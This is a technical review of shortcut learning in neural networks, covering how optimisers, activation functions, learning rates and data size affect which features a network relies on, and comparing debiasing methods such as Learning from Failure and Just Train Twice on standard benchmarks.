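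Whenever the shortcut was harder than the intended feature, the network ignored it. The network easily learned handwritten digits when they were the intended feature beside photographs, although the same digits made the model fail when they were a shortcut beside clothing. The last row is an exception to this otherwise clear pattern. The patch was the easiest feature, but accuracy did not fall to chance, and the standard deviation across the four runs was 20 points. A feature's lower depth evidently does not guarantee that the network will use only that feature.

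Both features predicted the labels perfectly, so the experiment did not test shortcuts that are harder to learn but fit the labels better. Murali and colleagues' claim that only the easier shortcuts do harm is therefore better supported when features are equally predictive than when they are not.

They formally define a shortcut as harmful to a model if the task is easier for that model with the correlation in place than with it broken. They show that harm depends on the model using a position shortcut like the one in the stars-and-moons images, with a white patch in one corner for even digits and in a different corner for odd ones. The patch misled a fully connected network, but not a network that processed each piece of the image separately and then pooled the results.

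Murali and colleagues also examined a naturally occurring shortcut. Doctors treat pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, by inserting a chest drain, so in a large public collection of chest X-rays a drain often accompanies the diagnosis. The researchers trained DenseNet-121, a common network for medical images, to detect the condition. Its area under the curve, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, was 0.94 when the sick patients had drains and 0.74 when they did not. The mean prediction depth was 53 on a version of the data where every sick patient had a drain and 75 on one where none did, so in this case the shortcut was also the easier feature.

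Murali and colleagues suggest using prediction depth as a warning during training. If the predictions for many images settle in the first few layers, the network is probably using an easy feature. In their experiments, this early peak was visible within two passes through the data. But an easy feature may be the right one. They treat an early peak as suspicious for pneumothorax because radiologists find the diagnosis difficult, a judgement that comes from outside the network. For a task such as telling handwritten digits apart, an early peak would not be suspicious.

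### The optimiser can reverse the order

Which feature is easier also depends on choices unrelated to the data, such as the training algorithm. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is gradient descent that uses a small random batch of examples at each step. Muon is a newer optimiser that developers have adopted for its speed, including for the language model DeepSeek-V4. It rescales each update to a weight matrix to be equally large in every direction in which the gradient is not zero.

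Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compare gradient descent with Muon in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, starting with a theory of networks without nonlinear units. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns the patterns linking inputs to outputs one at a time, strongest first, and a pattern of strength s takes a time proportional to 1/s. A simplified version of Muon learns all the patterns at the same speed, and each takes a time proportional to √s, so it finishes the weakest first. If one pattern is four times as strong as another, gradient descent takes four times as long to learn the weaker pattern as the stronger one, while simplified Muon takes half as long.

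To test how this affects reliance on shortcuts, they added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that depended on the digit, so that both the pixel and the handwriting predicted the label. They trained a small convolutional network on these images, then tested it on images where the pixel's position matched the wrong digit. The network followed the handwriting more often than the pixel when trained with SGD, but followed the pixel more often when trained with Muon.

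The result is awkward for the usual assumption that the shortcut is the easier feature. A single bright pixel is about as simple as a shortcut can be, but at the default brightness it was the weaker feature for SGD. A method that discouraged whatever SGD learned first would therefore have discouraged the handwriting. When Dragutinović and colleagues made the pixel brighter, the ranking of the optimisers reversed. SGD now concentrated on the dominant pixel, while Muon learned both features together and recognised more digits when the pixel was absent. This fits Hermann and colleagues' earlier finding that a feature becomes more available as its scale in the input grows.

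The comparison uses each network's peak accuracy on images without the pixel, and a designer without such images would not know when to stop training. The experiment is also small, with one simple network and ten passes through the data. It shows that the order can reverse, but gives little evidence about which optimiser would do better on a large natural dataset.

### Activation functions and learning rates

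In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the network's activation function, the rule that each hidden unit applies to its input. They represented the function as a chain of about 50 straight segments and optimised its shape in two nested loops. The inner loop trained a network from new random weights with the function held fixed. The outer loop adjusted the function to improve the trained network's performance on validation data.

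Teney and colleagues used images that combined an MNIST digit with a CIFAR-10 photograph, each of which predicted one of ten classes. A fully connected network with ReLU units used only the digit. When only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing. They then learned one activation function on validation images where only the photograph was informative, and another on images where only the digit was. Each function made the network rely more on the corresponding part of the image, although the training data were the same. The preference for digits therefore came partly from the ReLU units.

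Tuning the function for photographs only partly fixed the problem. The network was still less accurate on photographs than one trained on unambiguous photographs, and with enough further training it went back to relying mainly on the digits. The tuning also required validation data in which the shortcut no longer predicted the label, and anyone who has such data already knows a good deal about which feature to avoid.

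Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* that larger learning rates, meaning larger training steps, made networks rely less on shortcuts in Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10, digit-and-photograph images and several synthetic tasks. The pattern held for fully connected, convolutional and residual networks, and for a pretrained vision transformer on CelebA and Waterbirds. They raised the rate only up to the point where training broke down.

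Raising the learning rate did not change which feature the network learned first. Barsbey and colleagues accept that networks learn simple shortcuts early at any learning rate, and argue that the rate affects whether a network keeps them. At a high learning rate, the network's scores grow quickly while it still relies on the shortcut, so it becomes confidently wrong on examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label. Those examples then dominate the loss, and training on them makes the network stop relying on the shortcut.

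In the cows and camels example, suppose the network follows the background, with a margin of 1 on the 950 aligned images and −1 on the 50 conflicting ones. The conflicting images then account for about 18% of the total loss. If the network becomes more confident and the margins grow to 4 and −4, their share rises to about 92%. Barsbey and colleagues prove that the ratio of the conflicting images' loss to the aligned images' loss grows at least roughly exponentially as the scores scale up. They also found that final accuracy on unbiased test data tracked the conflicting examples' peak share of the loss during training.

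Puli and colleagues had suggested almost the opposite, that large learning rates help by keeping margins small. The two accounts could describe different stages of training, with scores growing rapidly before disruptive updates shrink them again, but neither group tested this. The finding means that a network's early behaviour is an unreliable guide to its final behaviour, because a shortcut can be easier in the sense of being learned first and still lose most of its influence.

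### When the amount of data changes what is easy

The parity experiments in *Sometimes less is more* vary how easy a feature is to learn by changing its length, since longer features are harder to learn. Each feature is a string of bits, and its value depends on whether a hidden half of those bits contains an even or odd number of ones. Randomly flipping that value in a chosen share of examples makes the feature less predictive without changing its length. The study compared fully connected networks with transformers (the architecture behind current language models), which read the bits as a sequence.

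Even for a single feature and architecture, how easy the feature was to learn depended on the training set. A transformer trained for 10,000 steps on 8,000 examples of a perfectly predictive 18-bit feature scored 75.7% on test data. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, it scored 50.1%, no better than guessing, and did not fit the training examples either. Raising the number of steps to 100,000, to match the larger dataset, brought its test score to 100%. The transformer could learn the feature, but more varied examples slowed its learning.

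Transformers were relatively less sensitive to noise in a feature, and more sensitive to its length, than fully connected networks. In one test, the data contained five weak features that each predicted the label 60% of the time and one strong feature that always predicted it. The weak features had two, four or six bits, and the strong one had up to 14. When every batch contained only new examples, which made memorising impossible, fully connected networks did better than they had on a fixed set of 8,000 examples. Transformers often did worse, and failed to learn the strong feature when it was long.

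With 8,000 examples, the shortest and easiest shortcuts interfered least, which complicates the idea that easier shortcuts always do more harm. Both architectures did poorly once the strong feature reached ten bits, except that the threshold was 14 bits when the weak features had only two bits each. Longer weak features may interfere more because they also give a network more irrelevant bits from which to memorise individual examples, but the experiment does not separate this from the effect of ease.

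Models can also learn to rely on a harder feature if it predicts better. In a test with two features, one had eight bits and a predictive power of 0.85, while the other had six to 12 bits and varied in predictive power. With at least 80,000 training examples, both architectures learned to use the better predictor in every case. The comparison between architectures is less reliable than this shared result because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and used a different learning rate and regularisation.

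### Text features in pretrained language models

A pretrained model has already learned many features, and some are much easier to extract than others when fine-tuning, the further training that adapts it to a particular task, begins. Lovering and colleagues (2021) tested whether this difference determines which features the model uses. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) reports that, in their experiments on artificial and natural language tasks, the amount of fine-tuning data a model needed before it relied on the relevant feature was connected to how easy that feature was to extract compared with the spurious one. *MultiContrievers* (2024) adds that the models relied on spurious features that were very extractable.

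Extractability is measured here with a probe, a small classifier that reads a feature from a model's internal activations. The score is a *description length*, roughly the number of bits needed to communicate the right labels with the probe's help. A shorter length means the feature is easier to extract. For the shortcut, the probe separates examples that contain only the shortcut from examples that contain neither feature. For the intended feature, it separates examples that contain both features from examples that contain only the shortcut. The measurement does not depend on which feature the fine-tuned model uses, so it avoids the circularity of the swap experiment.

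*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied this measure to GPT-2, an early language model, in tasks where training rewards the model for what it writes. Its title gives the main finding. In four tasks about toxic text, the shortcut's description length was 0.29, 0.45, 2.06 and 3.42 times that of the intended feature, so the shortcut was easier in two tasks and harder in the other two. This balance reflects the experimental design, but it let the study test both cases.

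An informal experiment from 2026 extended the idea to 37 features of written passages, from the language of the text to whether it contains lies. In one case, a model learned to separate Spanish passages containing code from English passages of prose. Language and code predicted the label equally well in training, so the model could have used either. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it classified the passages by language.

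The researcher ran the same test on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, for all 663 pairs of features that could be combined in this way. Each pair was tested once with the correlation in each direction, for a total of 1,326 contests. In each contest, fine-tuning changed the whole model, while a probe learned only a linear rule on the activations of the unchanged model.

The researcher scored each contest between two features by the classifier's average log-odds of following one over the other on the two unseen combinations. The researcher then fitted a single strength score to each feature so that the difference between two scores approximated the outcome of their contest, much as with chess ratings. To test the scores, the researcher refitted them without one pair and predicted that pair's winner. The prediction was right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. If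 one feature beat a second and the second beat a third, the first almost always beat the third.

Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits throughout a passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy, harmful advice and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. A classifier trained to detect lies would therefore be vulnerable to many shortcuts if its examples of lying also differed from the honest ones in tone, style or format. Making the lies more blatant helped fine-tuned models somewhat and probes hardly at all. One fine-tuned model still classified passages by their unemotional tone even when every sentence was an absurd falsehood.

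Which features were easier again depended on the method, and the rankings from probes and fine-tuning had a correlation of only 0.63. For probes, a feature's strength closely matched how far it moved the model's average activations. This relationship was much weaker for fine-tuning. Each method's ranking carried over well to four other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning.

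Naming the wanted feature in the prompt can also change which of two equally predictive features a model learns, without any change to the labels. When the instructions told the model to classify passages by, for example, how many specific figures they contained, fine-tuning shifted the model towards that feature in a large majority of cases. Probes barely shifted, even though the activations they read came from a passage that followed the instructions. With a 27-billion-parameter model, naming the feature helped fine-tuning even for difficult features such as lying.

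Adding conflicting examples also helped. When the training data included one of the two missing combinations, labelled by the weaker feature, the model classified the remaining combination correctly in 69% of pairs. It failed consistently when one feature was much stronger than the other, and most of those failures involved behaviours such as lying.

A single score per feature is still a simplification. A model fine-tuned to distinguish confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned to use mood. When the researcher reversed the pairing, so that confident passages were sad and hedged ones happy, the model learned to use confidence instead. The researcher could not explain when the learned feature changes in this way. When two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced models that gave the same answer to nearly every passage.

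The researcher reports that a person designed the experiments, an AI system carried out most of them, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The researcher thinks at least one conclusion is more likely than not to be wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%. The biggest worry is the passages, which other language models wrote and labelled. The high accuracy on held-out pairs makes it unlikely that the ranking is noise, but a flaw in how the passages were written could affect every contest that involves a given feature.

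### Why the benchmarks do not give a rate

In the 37-feature experiment, either feature of a pair could be the intended one, with the other as the shortcut. If the intended feature were chosen at random, the shortcut would be the stronger feature half the time, whatever the strengths were. Any higher rate in practice must come from how people choose tasks and how shortcuts arise. People often want models to recognise abstract things, such as an animal's identity or a speaker's honesty, and the features that happen to occur with them are often concrete, such as scenery or tone. That makes easy shortcuts plausible, but this argument about typical tasks is not a measurement of how often they occur.

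The standard datasets cannot show how often the shortcut is the easier feature, because their designers selected for easy shortcuts. Barsbey and colleagues state that each of their shortcut datasets pairs a simple shortcut with a more complex intended feature. Dragutinović and colleagues define spurious features as simpler ones. The stacked-image experiment has three easy and three hard shortcuts, but Murali and colleagues chose that split to give every intended feature one of each.

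Natural examples are also subject to a selection effect. Researchers knew about chest drains because the drains had already distorted results. If a shortcut is harder to learn than the intended feature, accuracy tends to stay the same when the shortcut stops working, so nobody has a reason to look for it. Collections of known failures will therefore overrepresent easy shortcuts, even if most unreliable correlations in natural data are hard to learn.

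Estimating how often the shortcut is the easier feature in natural data would require a list of the features a model could use, a way to tell which will stop predicting the label, and a measure of how easy each is to learn. Barsbey and colleagues call quantifying spurious correlations in natural datasets an open problem. They instead calculated how much a network's decisions on ordinary CIFAR images depended on background pixels. Networks trained with larger learning rates were more accurate and depended less on the background, which suggests that even a standard benchmark contains some easy but unhelpful features. However, the measure does not show how easy the background was to learn compared with the object, or how many images it affected.

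Other evidence from standard image datasets favours the easy features. Teney and colleagues searched for better activation functions on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house numbers, but gained very little over ReLU. When they started the search from ReLU, they found a smooth variant much like one already in wide use. On 16 tabular datasets, the best level of complexity varied, and the simplest functions worked best for some. However, these test sets came from the same sources as the training sets, so a shortcut that held in both would have counted as a useful feature.

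## Training on the examples that a biased model gets wrong

In the cows and camels example, a model that follows only the background misclassifies exactly the 50 conflicting images. Several methods use such a model's errors to find conflicting examples without group labels, then give those examples more weight when training another model. These methods need the first model to have learned the shortcut and little else, so they assume that the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature. They also need some conflicting examples in the training data.

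### Fitting what a known shortcut leaves unexplained

The task is simplest when the designer already knows the shortcut and can build a model that uses nothing else. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) does this for natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses in the standard datasets and often produced a contradiction by adding "not", so negation predicts the label "contradiction". High word overlap between the premise and hypothesis predicts entailment.

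He and colleagues first train a biased classifier on input that is deliberately insufficient, such as the hypothesis alone, or a few hand-picked features for word overlap and negation. They then freeze it and train the main classifier on the full sentences, adding the two classifiers' scores before computing the loss. If f_s is the biased classifier's score, f_d the main classifier's score and L the loss, training adjusts only f_d to minimise the average of

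L( f_s(x) + f_d(x), y )

At test time, only the main classifier, f_d, makes predictions, without the biased classifier, f_s. During training, the main classifier learns the *residual*, which is whatever the biased classifier left unexplained. If the biased classifier gives the right label a probability near 1, the example contributes almost nothing to the gradient. If it gives every label the same probability, the example contributes as much as in ordinary training.

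In the cows and camels example, a background-only model fitted to the training data gives the right label a probability of 0.95 on aligned images and 0.05 on conflicting ones. The main model therefore starts at the balance point calculated earlier. There, the two kinds of image have equal and opposite effects on the background weight, and the gradient on shape is 95, so the model initially learns shape but not background.

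He and colleagues tested the method on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words whether or not one entails the other. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not entail "The lawyer visited the doctor". They trained BERT, a pretrained language model, on the large inference dataset MultiNLI. With ordinary training, BERT's F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) on non-entailing pairs were 7.8, 0.4 and 11.9 for the three kinds of pair in HANS. Residual fitting with the hand-picked features raised these scores to 70.9, 41.2 and 61.0, but lowered accuracy on MultiNLI from 84.5% to 81.7%. The drop was much larger for a simpler model that ignores word order, from 72.2% to 58.8%.

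He and colleagues also tried deleting every training example that the biased classifier got right. With the hand-picked features, BERT then scored between 4.7 and 10.0 on the entailing pairs in HANS and about 66 to 67 on the others, close to the scores of a model that always answers "not entailed". Deletion had apparently reversed the shortcut. The same would happen with the cows and camels if a designer kept only the 50 conflicting images, because the background would then predict the label perfectly, with grass now indicating "camel".

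Residual fitting cannot help if the shortcut gives the correct label for every training example. He and colleagues considered a version of the task in which each training hypothesis began with the correct label. A biased classifier would predict every label perfectly, so the main classifier would receive no gradient and learn nothing.

### Two networks trained side by side

Learning from Failure, the method that Nam and colleagues built on their swap experiment, does not require the designer to know what the shortcut is. It trains two networks at the same time on the same batches. The biased network is meant to rely on whatever is easiest to learn, and the main network's training gives more weight to examples that the biased network performs poorly on.

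The biased network uses *generalised cross-entropy*. If p is the probability that it gives the right label, its loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

where q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the usual loss, −log p. The gradient is p^q times the usual gradient, so examples that the network already gets right keep most of their influence and the others lose it. With q = 0.7, for example, an example with p = 0.9 keeps about 93% of its usual gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps about 20%. Conflicting examples would normally correct a network that had begun to follow the shortcut. Here they have much less effect, so the network's early preference reinforces itself.

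The main network uses the ordinary loss, but multiplies each example's loss by a weight:

W = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D)

CE_B and CE_D are the biased and main networks' ordinary cross-entropy losses on that example. Suppose the main network gives the right label a probability of 0.6, so CE_D is 0.51. If the biased network gives it 0.95, CE_B is 0.05 and W is about 0.09. If the biased network gives it 0.05, CE_B is 3.00 and W is about 0.85. With 95 aligned examples of the first kind and five conflicting examples of the second, the aligned ones have a total weight of 8.7 and the conflicting ones 4.3, which raises the conflicting examples' share of the total weight from 5% to about 33%.

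The weights change as the main network learns. If it gives the right label a probability of 0.95 on every example, the weight of an aligned example rises to 0.5 and the conflicting examples' share falls back to about 9%. The method works only if the two networks come to differ. If the main network learned the same shortcut as the biased one and gave the same probabilities, every weight would be 0.5, and the method would amount to ordinary training with smaller steps.

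In Nam and colleagues' own tests, Learning from Failure lost most or all of its advantage over ordinary training without the special loss. On Colored MNIST with 99% aligned images, it scored 74.01% on images where digit and colour were unrelated. When they trained the biased network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, the score fell to 49.90%, no better than ordinary training. On the first variant of Corrupted CIFAR-10, it fell from 41.37% to 25.15%, less than three points better than ordinary training. They attribute this to the ordinary network also learning part of the intended feature, so its losses no longer distinguish the conflicting examples.

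The table gives accuracy, averaged over three runs, on test images where the shortcut and the label are unrelated. In each cell, the number before the arrow is for ordinary training and the number after it is for Learning from Failure.

| Dataset | 95% aligned | 98% aligned | 99% aligned | 99.5% aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 77.63% → 85.39% | 62.29% → 80.48% | 50.34% → 74.01% | 35.34% → 63.39% |
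| Corrupted CIFAR-10, variant 1 | 45.24% → 59.95% | 30.21% → 49.43% | 22.72% → 41.37% | 17.93% → 31.66% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, variant 2 | 41.27% → 58.57% | 28.29% → 48.75% | 20.71% → 41.29% | 17.37% → 34.11% |

When 99.5% of images are aligned, only about 300 of the 60,000 images in Colored MNIST are conflicting, so a gain of 28 points is large. But Nam and colleagues had already found that the shortcut was the easier feature in these datasets. The method also lowered accuracy on aligned images. In the Colored MNIST run whose learning curves they show, the ordinary network reached 100% on aligned images and about 50% on conflicting ones, while the main network scored about 80% on both.

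The shortcuts in the other tests were less artificial. In CelebA, where gender was the shortcut, accuracy with all groups weighted equally rose from 70.25% to 84.24% for hair colour, but only from 62.00% to 66.20% for heavy makeup. Nam and colleagues also collected photographs of six actions and trained on those that showed each action in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall. Average accuracy on photographs of the same actions in other places rose from 51.85% to 62.98%. Because the training set included only typical places, this gain probably came from images that were hard for other reasons, for example because the place was difficult to see.

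The method still needs some knowledge of the shortcut. Nam and colleagues describe this as a yes-or-no answer to whether the network learns the shortcut before the intended feature, as it did in their experiments.

### Training the same network twice

In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) train two networks one after the other, both with an ordinary loss. They train the first for a limited number of passes through the data, T, and collect the training examples that it misclassifies. They then train the second from scratch on a dataset that contains each of these errors λ times and every other example once. The limit on T is essential because a large network eventually fits every training example, leaving no errors to collect. On Waterbirds, the method worked well when T was between 40 and 60 passes and worse when T was much smaller or larger.

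The table shows worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues' method, group DRO, uses group labels for the whole training set and minimises the loss on the group with the highest loss. Liu and colleagues treat its accuracy as an approximate upper limit.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6% | 47.2% | 67.9% | 57.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 58.8% |
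| Just Train Twice | 86.7% | 81.1% | 72.6% | 69.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. Its average accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training on all four datasets, by 1.5 points on CivilComments and 7.6 on CelebA. (Puli and colleagues found a much smaller gain on Waterbirds, so its size is uncertain.)

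Most of the errors came from outside the worst group. Liu and colleagues checked this using group labels, which the method itself does not use. In Waterbirds, the errors included 87.5% of the training images in the worst group, waterbirds on land, but these images made up only 19.1% of the errors. In the other datasets, the worst group made up between 2.2% and 9.4% of the errors. This is still well above its share of the training data, which was about 1% in each case.

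Roughly half of the errors in Waterbirds were waterbirds on water, which are not conflicting examples. These images were 2.4 times as common among the errors as in the training data, where they made up about 22%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network got them wrong because waterbirds are the rarer class. When they removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%, so part of the gain came from correcting the class imbalance rather than from finding images with misleading backgrounds. The particular images hardly mattered, since accuracy was still 86% when Liu and colleagues replaced each error with a random image from the same group.

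Liu and colleagues chose T, λ and the other settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. Learning from Failure fell further, to 44.1% and 24.4%. All four figures are lower than those for ordinary training with settings chosen using group labels.

The labelled set can be small. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough to reach 86.9% worst-group accuracy, although half that number gave only 76.0%. But somebody still has to know what the shortcut is to label them. The labels also let a designer check whether upweighting lowers worst-group accuracy and, if it does, set λ = 1, which is ordinary training.

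### Using the losses to choose a tenth of the data

A more recent method, from Fazla and Hashemi's *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), uses a biased model to choose training data rather than to weight it. They argue that a single measure of an example's difficulty mostly reflects the shortcut. For example, an ordinary bird on the wrong background looks harder than a strange bird on the right one. They therefore try to measure the difficulty of the shortcut and the intended feature separately.

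They first train a biased model, giving more weight to the examples on which its loss is already low. After each pass through the data, an example's weight becomes e^(−loss/median loss), so an example with almost no loss has a weight near 1, one with the median loss has 0.37, and one with four times the median has 0.02. They then freeze this model and train a second one on its residual, much as He and colleagues did. For each model, they average an example's loss over all the passes, which takes little compute and approximates how much a network has to memorise the example instead of learning it from others. A high average loss in the biased model suggests that the shortcut does not fit the example, and a high average loss in the residual model suggests that the intended feature is difficult.

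Fazla and Hashemi first select examples that have a high loss under the biased model. If these do not fill the quota, they add examples that the shortcut fits. For a large quota, they add those whose intended feature is easiest, and for a small one, they draw from the whole range of difficulty. They then train an ordinary network on the selected tenth of the data, weighting the classes equally.

The table compares worst-group accuracy for the same kind of network trained on all the data, on a random tenth, on a random tenth with equal numbers from each group, and on the selected tenth. Only the group-balanced tenth required group labels. In this version of Colored MNIST, 99.5% of the images are aligned. MetaShift and UrbanCars-B are also image datasets with known shortcuts.

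| Training data | Waterbirds | Colored MNIST | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.15% | 56.61% | 73.15% | 66.00% |
| Random tenth | 62.15% | 1.82% | 65.97% | 51.07% |
| Group-balanced tenth | 92.67% | 71.68% | 70.14% | 84.00% |
| Selected tenth | 91.91% | 83.37% | 79.40% | 84.27% |

On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, the method did about as well as sampling with group labels, so balancing the groups could explain most of the gain there. It did better on the other two datasets, though the group-balanced score on Colored MNIST varied by about 14 points between runs. Average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 97.97% to 92.83%.

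Selecting examples by a single error score was much less reliable. Choosing the 10% of examples with the largest early prediction errors gave 88.13% on Waterbirds but only 28.53% on UrbanCars-B, well below the result from a random 10%. This supports Fazla and Hashemi's argument for separating the two kinds of difficulty. Their comparison with other debiasing methods is weaker because they copied many of those methods' Waterbirds and Colored MNIST scores from earlier papers instead of running the methods under the same conditions.

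### When the errors point to something else

Fazla and Hashemi also give a condition under which early losses should identify conflicting examples. Let β_s and β_c be the strengths of the shortcut and the intended feature, meaning how quickly a network would learn each, and let α be the share of aligned examples. In a simplified, approximately linear model of a wide network, they prove that aligned examples have below-chance losses and conflicting examples above-chance losses early in training if

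β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

The shortcut needs to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the intended feature when 95% of examples are aligned, but five times as strong when 60% are. So being the easier feature is not enough when the correlation is weak.

If the inequality is reversed, the same reasoning implies that the network learns the intended feature first, so its errors are mostly unusual examples and wrong labels. Suppose an early model has learned to tell the cows from the camels by shape, and 30 of the 1,000 images have the wrong label. The model's errors are those 30 images. If Just Train Twice repeats each of them 50 times, they make up 1,500 of the 2,470 images in the new training set. Shape now points to the wrong label in 61% of the set, so training would reward the new network for reversing the rule its designer wanted.

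A designer could notice this by looking at the errors, at least in a small dataset of photographs. Without inspection or group labels, the procedure cannot distinguish a conflicting image from a mislabelled one, because both have a high loss in the biased model and therefore receive more weight.

### Two features learned together

The biased model's errors can also be uninformative when the shortcut is easier to learn than the intended feature, if the network learns the two at overlapping times. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) built artificial tasks to study this in *Complexity Matters*. Each input is a list of values, each either +1 or −1. One set of values determines the intended feature, which always matches the label. A separate set determines the shortcut, which matches the label in a chosen share of examples. The remaining values are noise.

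They used two kinds of function for these features. A *parity* is the product of d values. A network gains nothing from knowing only some of them, because a single missing value can reverse the answer. A *staircase* is positive or negative according to the sign of

x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x_d

A network can learn the first term of a staircase function, improve its accuracy, and use that progress to learn the next term. Both staircases and parities get harder to learn as d grows, but parities get harder much faster. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases more like real data, partly because the learning curves look similar.

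In parity tasks with a much simpler shortcut, the network followed the shortcut almost completely before it began to learn the intended feature. Just Train Twice and a related method called SPARE then identified the examples that conflicted with the shortcut. In staircase tasks, the network made progress on both features at once, so its errors never came mainly from the shortcut.

Qiu and colleagues' hard staircase task used 60,000 examples, of which 90% were aligned and the other 6,000 or so were conflicting. The shortcut had length 10 and the intended feature had length 14. They measured how well a method found the conflicting examples with the Jaccard score, which divides the number of examples in both the selected set and the true set by the number in either. A method that selected 6,000 examples and got 4,000 right would score 4,000/8,000, or 0.5. No method reached 0.5, even though the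 researchers checked the biased model after every pass and could take the best result. After they upsampled the best set they had found, worst-group accuracy was 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two classes.

Qiu and colleagues found the same result with photographs. They paired images of cats or dogs, the intended feature, with images of cars or trucks, which matched the label 95% of the time. The Jaccard score again stayed below 0.5, and upsampling gave a worst-group accuracy of 53%.

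These networks could learn the intended features. When the shortcut was unrelated to the label in training, they averaged about 88% on the staircase task and 85% on the photographs. Retraining only the last layer of the biased networks on group-balanced data gave about 81% and 78% on the same tasks. So the biased networks had learned a good deal about the intended feature, but their errors did not show which examples to upweight.

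A shortcut can do harm even if it is only slightly easier to learn than the intended feature. With unlimited data, Qiu and colleagues found that a shortcut nearly as complex as the intended feature still slowed the learning of that feature considerably. With limited data, slower learning meant lower final accuracy. Some shortcuts therefore damage a model but are too similar in difficulty to the intended feature for these methods to find.

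### When few examples contain a shortcut

In the standard benchmarks, every example has a value of the shortcut that strongly suggests one label. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that this is unusual, and that Learning from Failure and similar methods depend on it. They measure two properties of a dataset. The *magnitude* of a shortcut value a is how far it changes the distribution of labels:

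magnitude(a) = KL( P(y), P(y | s = a) )

Here y is the label, s is the shortcut, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and larger the more they differ. The *prevalence* is the share of examples whose shortcut value exceeds some threshold in magnitude.

In the cows and camels example, half of all images show cows, but 95% of the images with grass do. The magnitude of grass is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.05), or about 0.83, and sand has the same magnitude. Every image shows grass or sand, so the prevalence is 1 at any threshold below 0.83. If only 80 of the 1,000 images contained a revealing object, such as a milking machine, and the other 920 had no clue apart from the animal, the object's magnitude could be just as high, but the prevalence would be 0.08.

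Kuang and colleagues report that figure for COCO, a large collection of photographs from the internet in which skateboards tend to appear with men. For COMPAS, a dataset of risk scores for people convicted of crimes, they found a prevalence of 0.15 for race and the assigned risk level. Both figures use a threshold of 0.1, at which the benchmarks have a prevalence of 1. They also show mathematically that, with two labels and two shortcut values, high prevalence requires the shortcut and the label to be divided in nearly the same proportions, because otherwise the two values cannot both be strong clues. A skateboard may strongly suggest that a photograph shows a man, but most photographs have no skateboard, and its absence gives little information about the person's gender.

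These measurements cover one chosen pair of attributes in each dataset, so they don't establish how common shortcuts are in natural data. They do show that the benchmarks leave out a plausible kind of shortcut, one that is strong but rare.

To see how this affects training, Kuang and colleagues made versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 in which the shortcut was common and strong, rare and strong, rare and weak, or absent. The table gives average accuracy on balanced test data. The last column adds their proposed fix.

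| Dataset | Shortcut in training | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Common, strong | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Colored MNIST | Rare, strong | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Colored MNIST | Rare, weak | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| Colored MNIST | None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Common, strong | 35.4% | 39.0% | 41.5% |
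| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Rare, strong | 65.1% | 54.1% | 63.0% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Rare, weak | 64.3% | 55.4% | 62.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | None | 67.9% | 52.0% | 57.3% |

Learning from Failure helped only when the shortcut was common. In every other case it did 9 to 27 points worse than ordinary training. Kuang and colleagues attribute this to the neutral examples, which contain no strong shortcut in either direction. When most examples are neutral, the biased network learns the intended feature from them and predicts them well. These examples then get low weights, so the main network learns little from the examples that would teach it the intended feature without interference. The weights that Kuang and colleagues recorded during training are consistent with this explanation.

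Their fix, called *Debias in Destruction*, is to destroy the intended feature in the biased network's input. If the designer wants the main network to use shape, the biased network trains on images cut into patches and shuffled, which removes most of the shape but leaves colour and texture. It can then learn the shortcut but not much else. This is close to He and colleagues' use of insufficient input, except that the designer has to know only the intended feature and not the shortcut. (Another way to keep the biased model from learning too much is to limit its capacity.)

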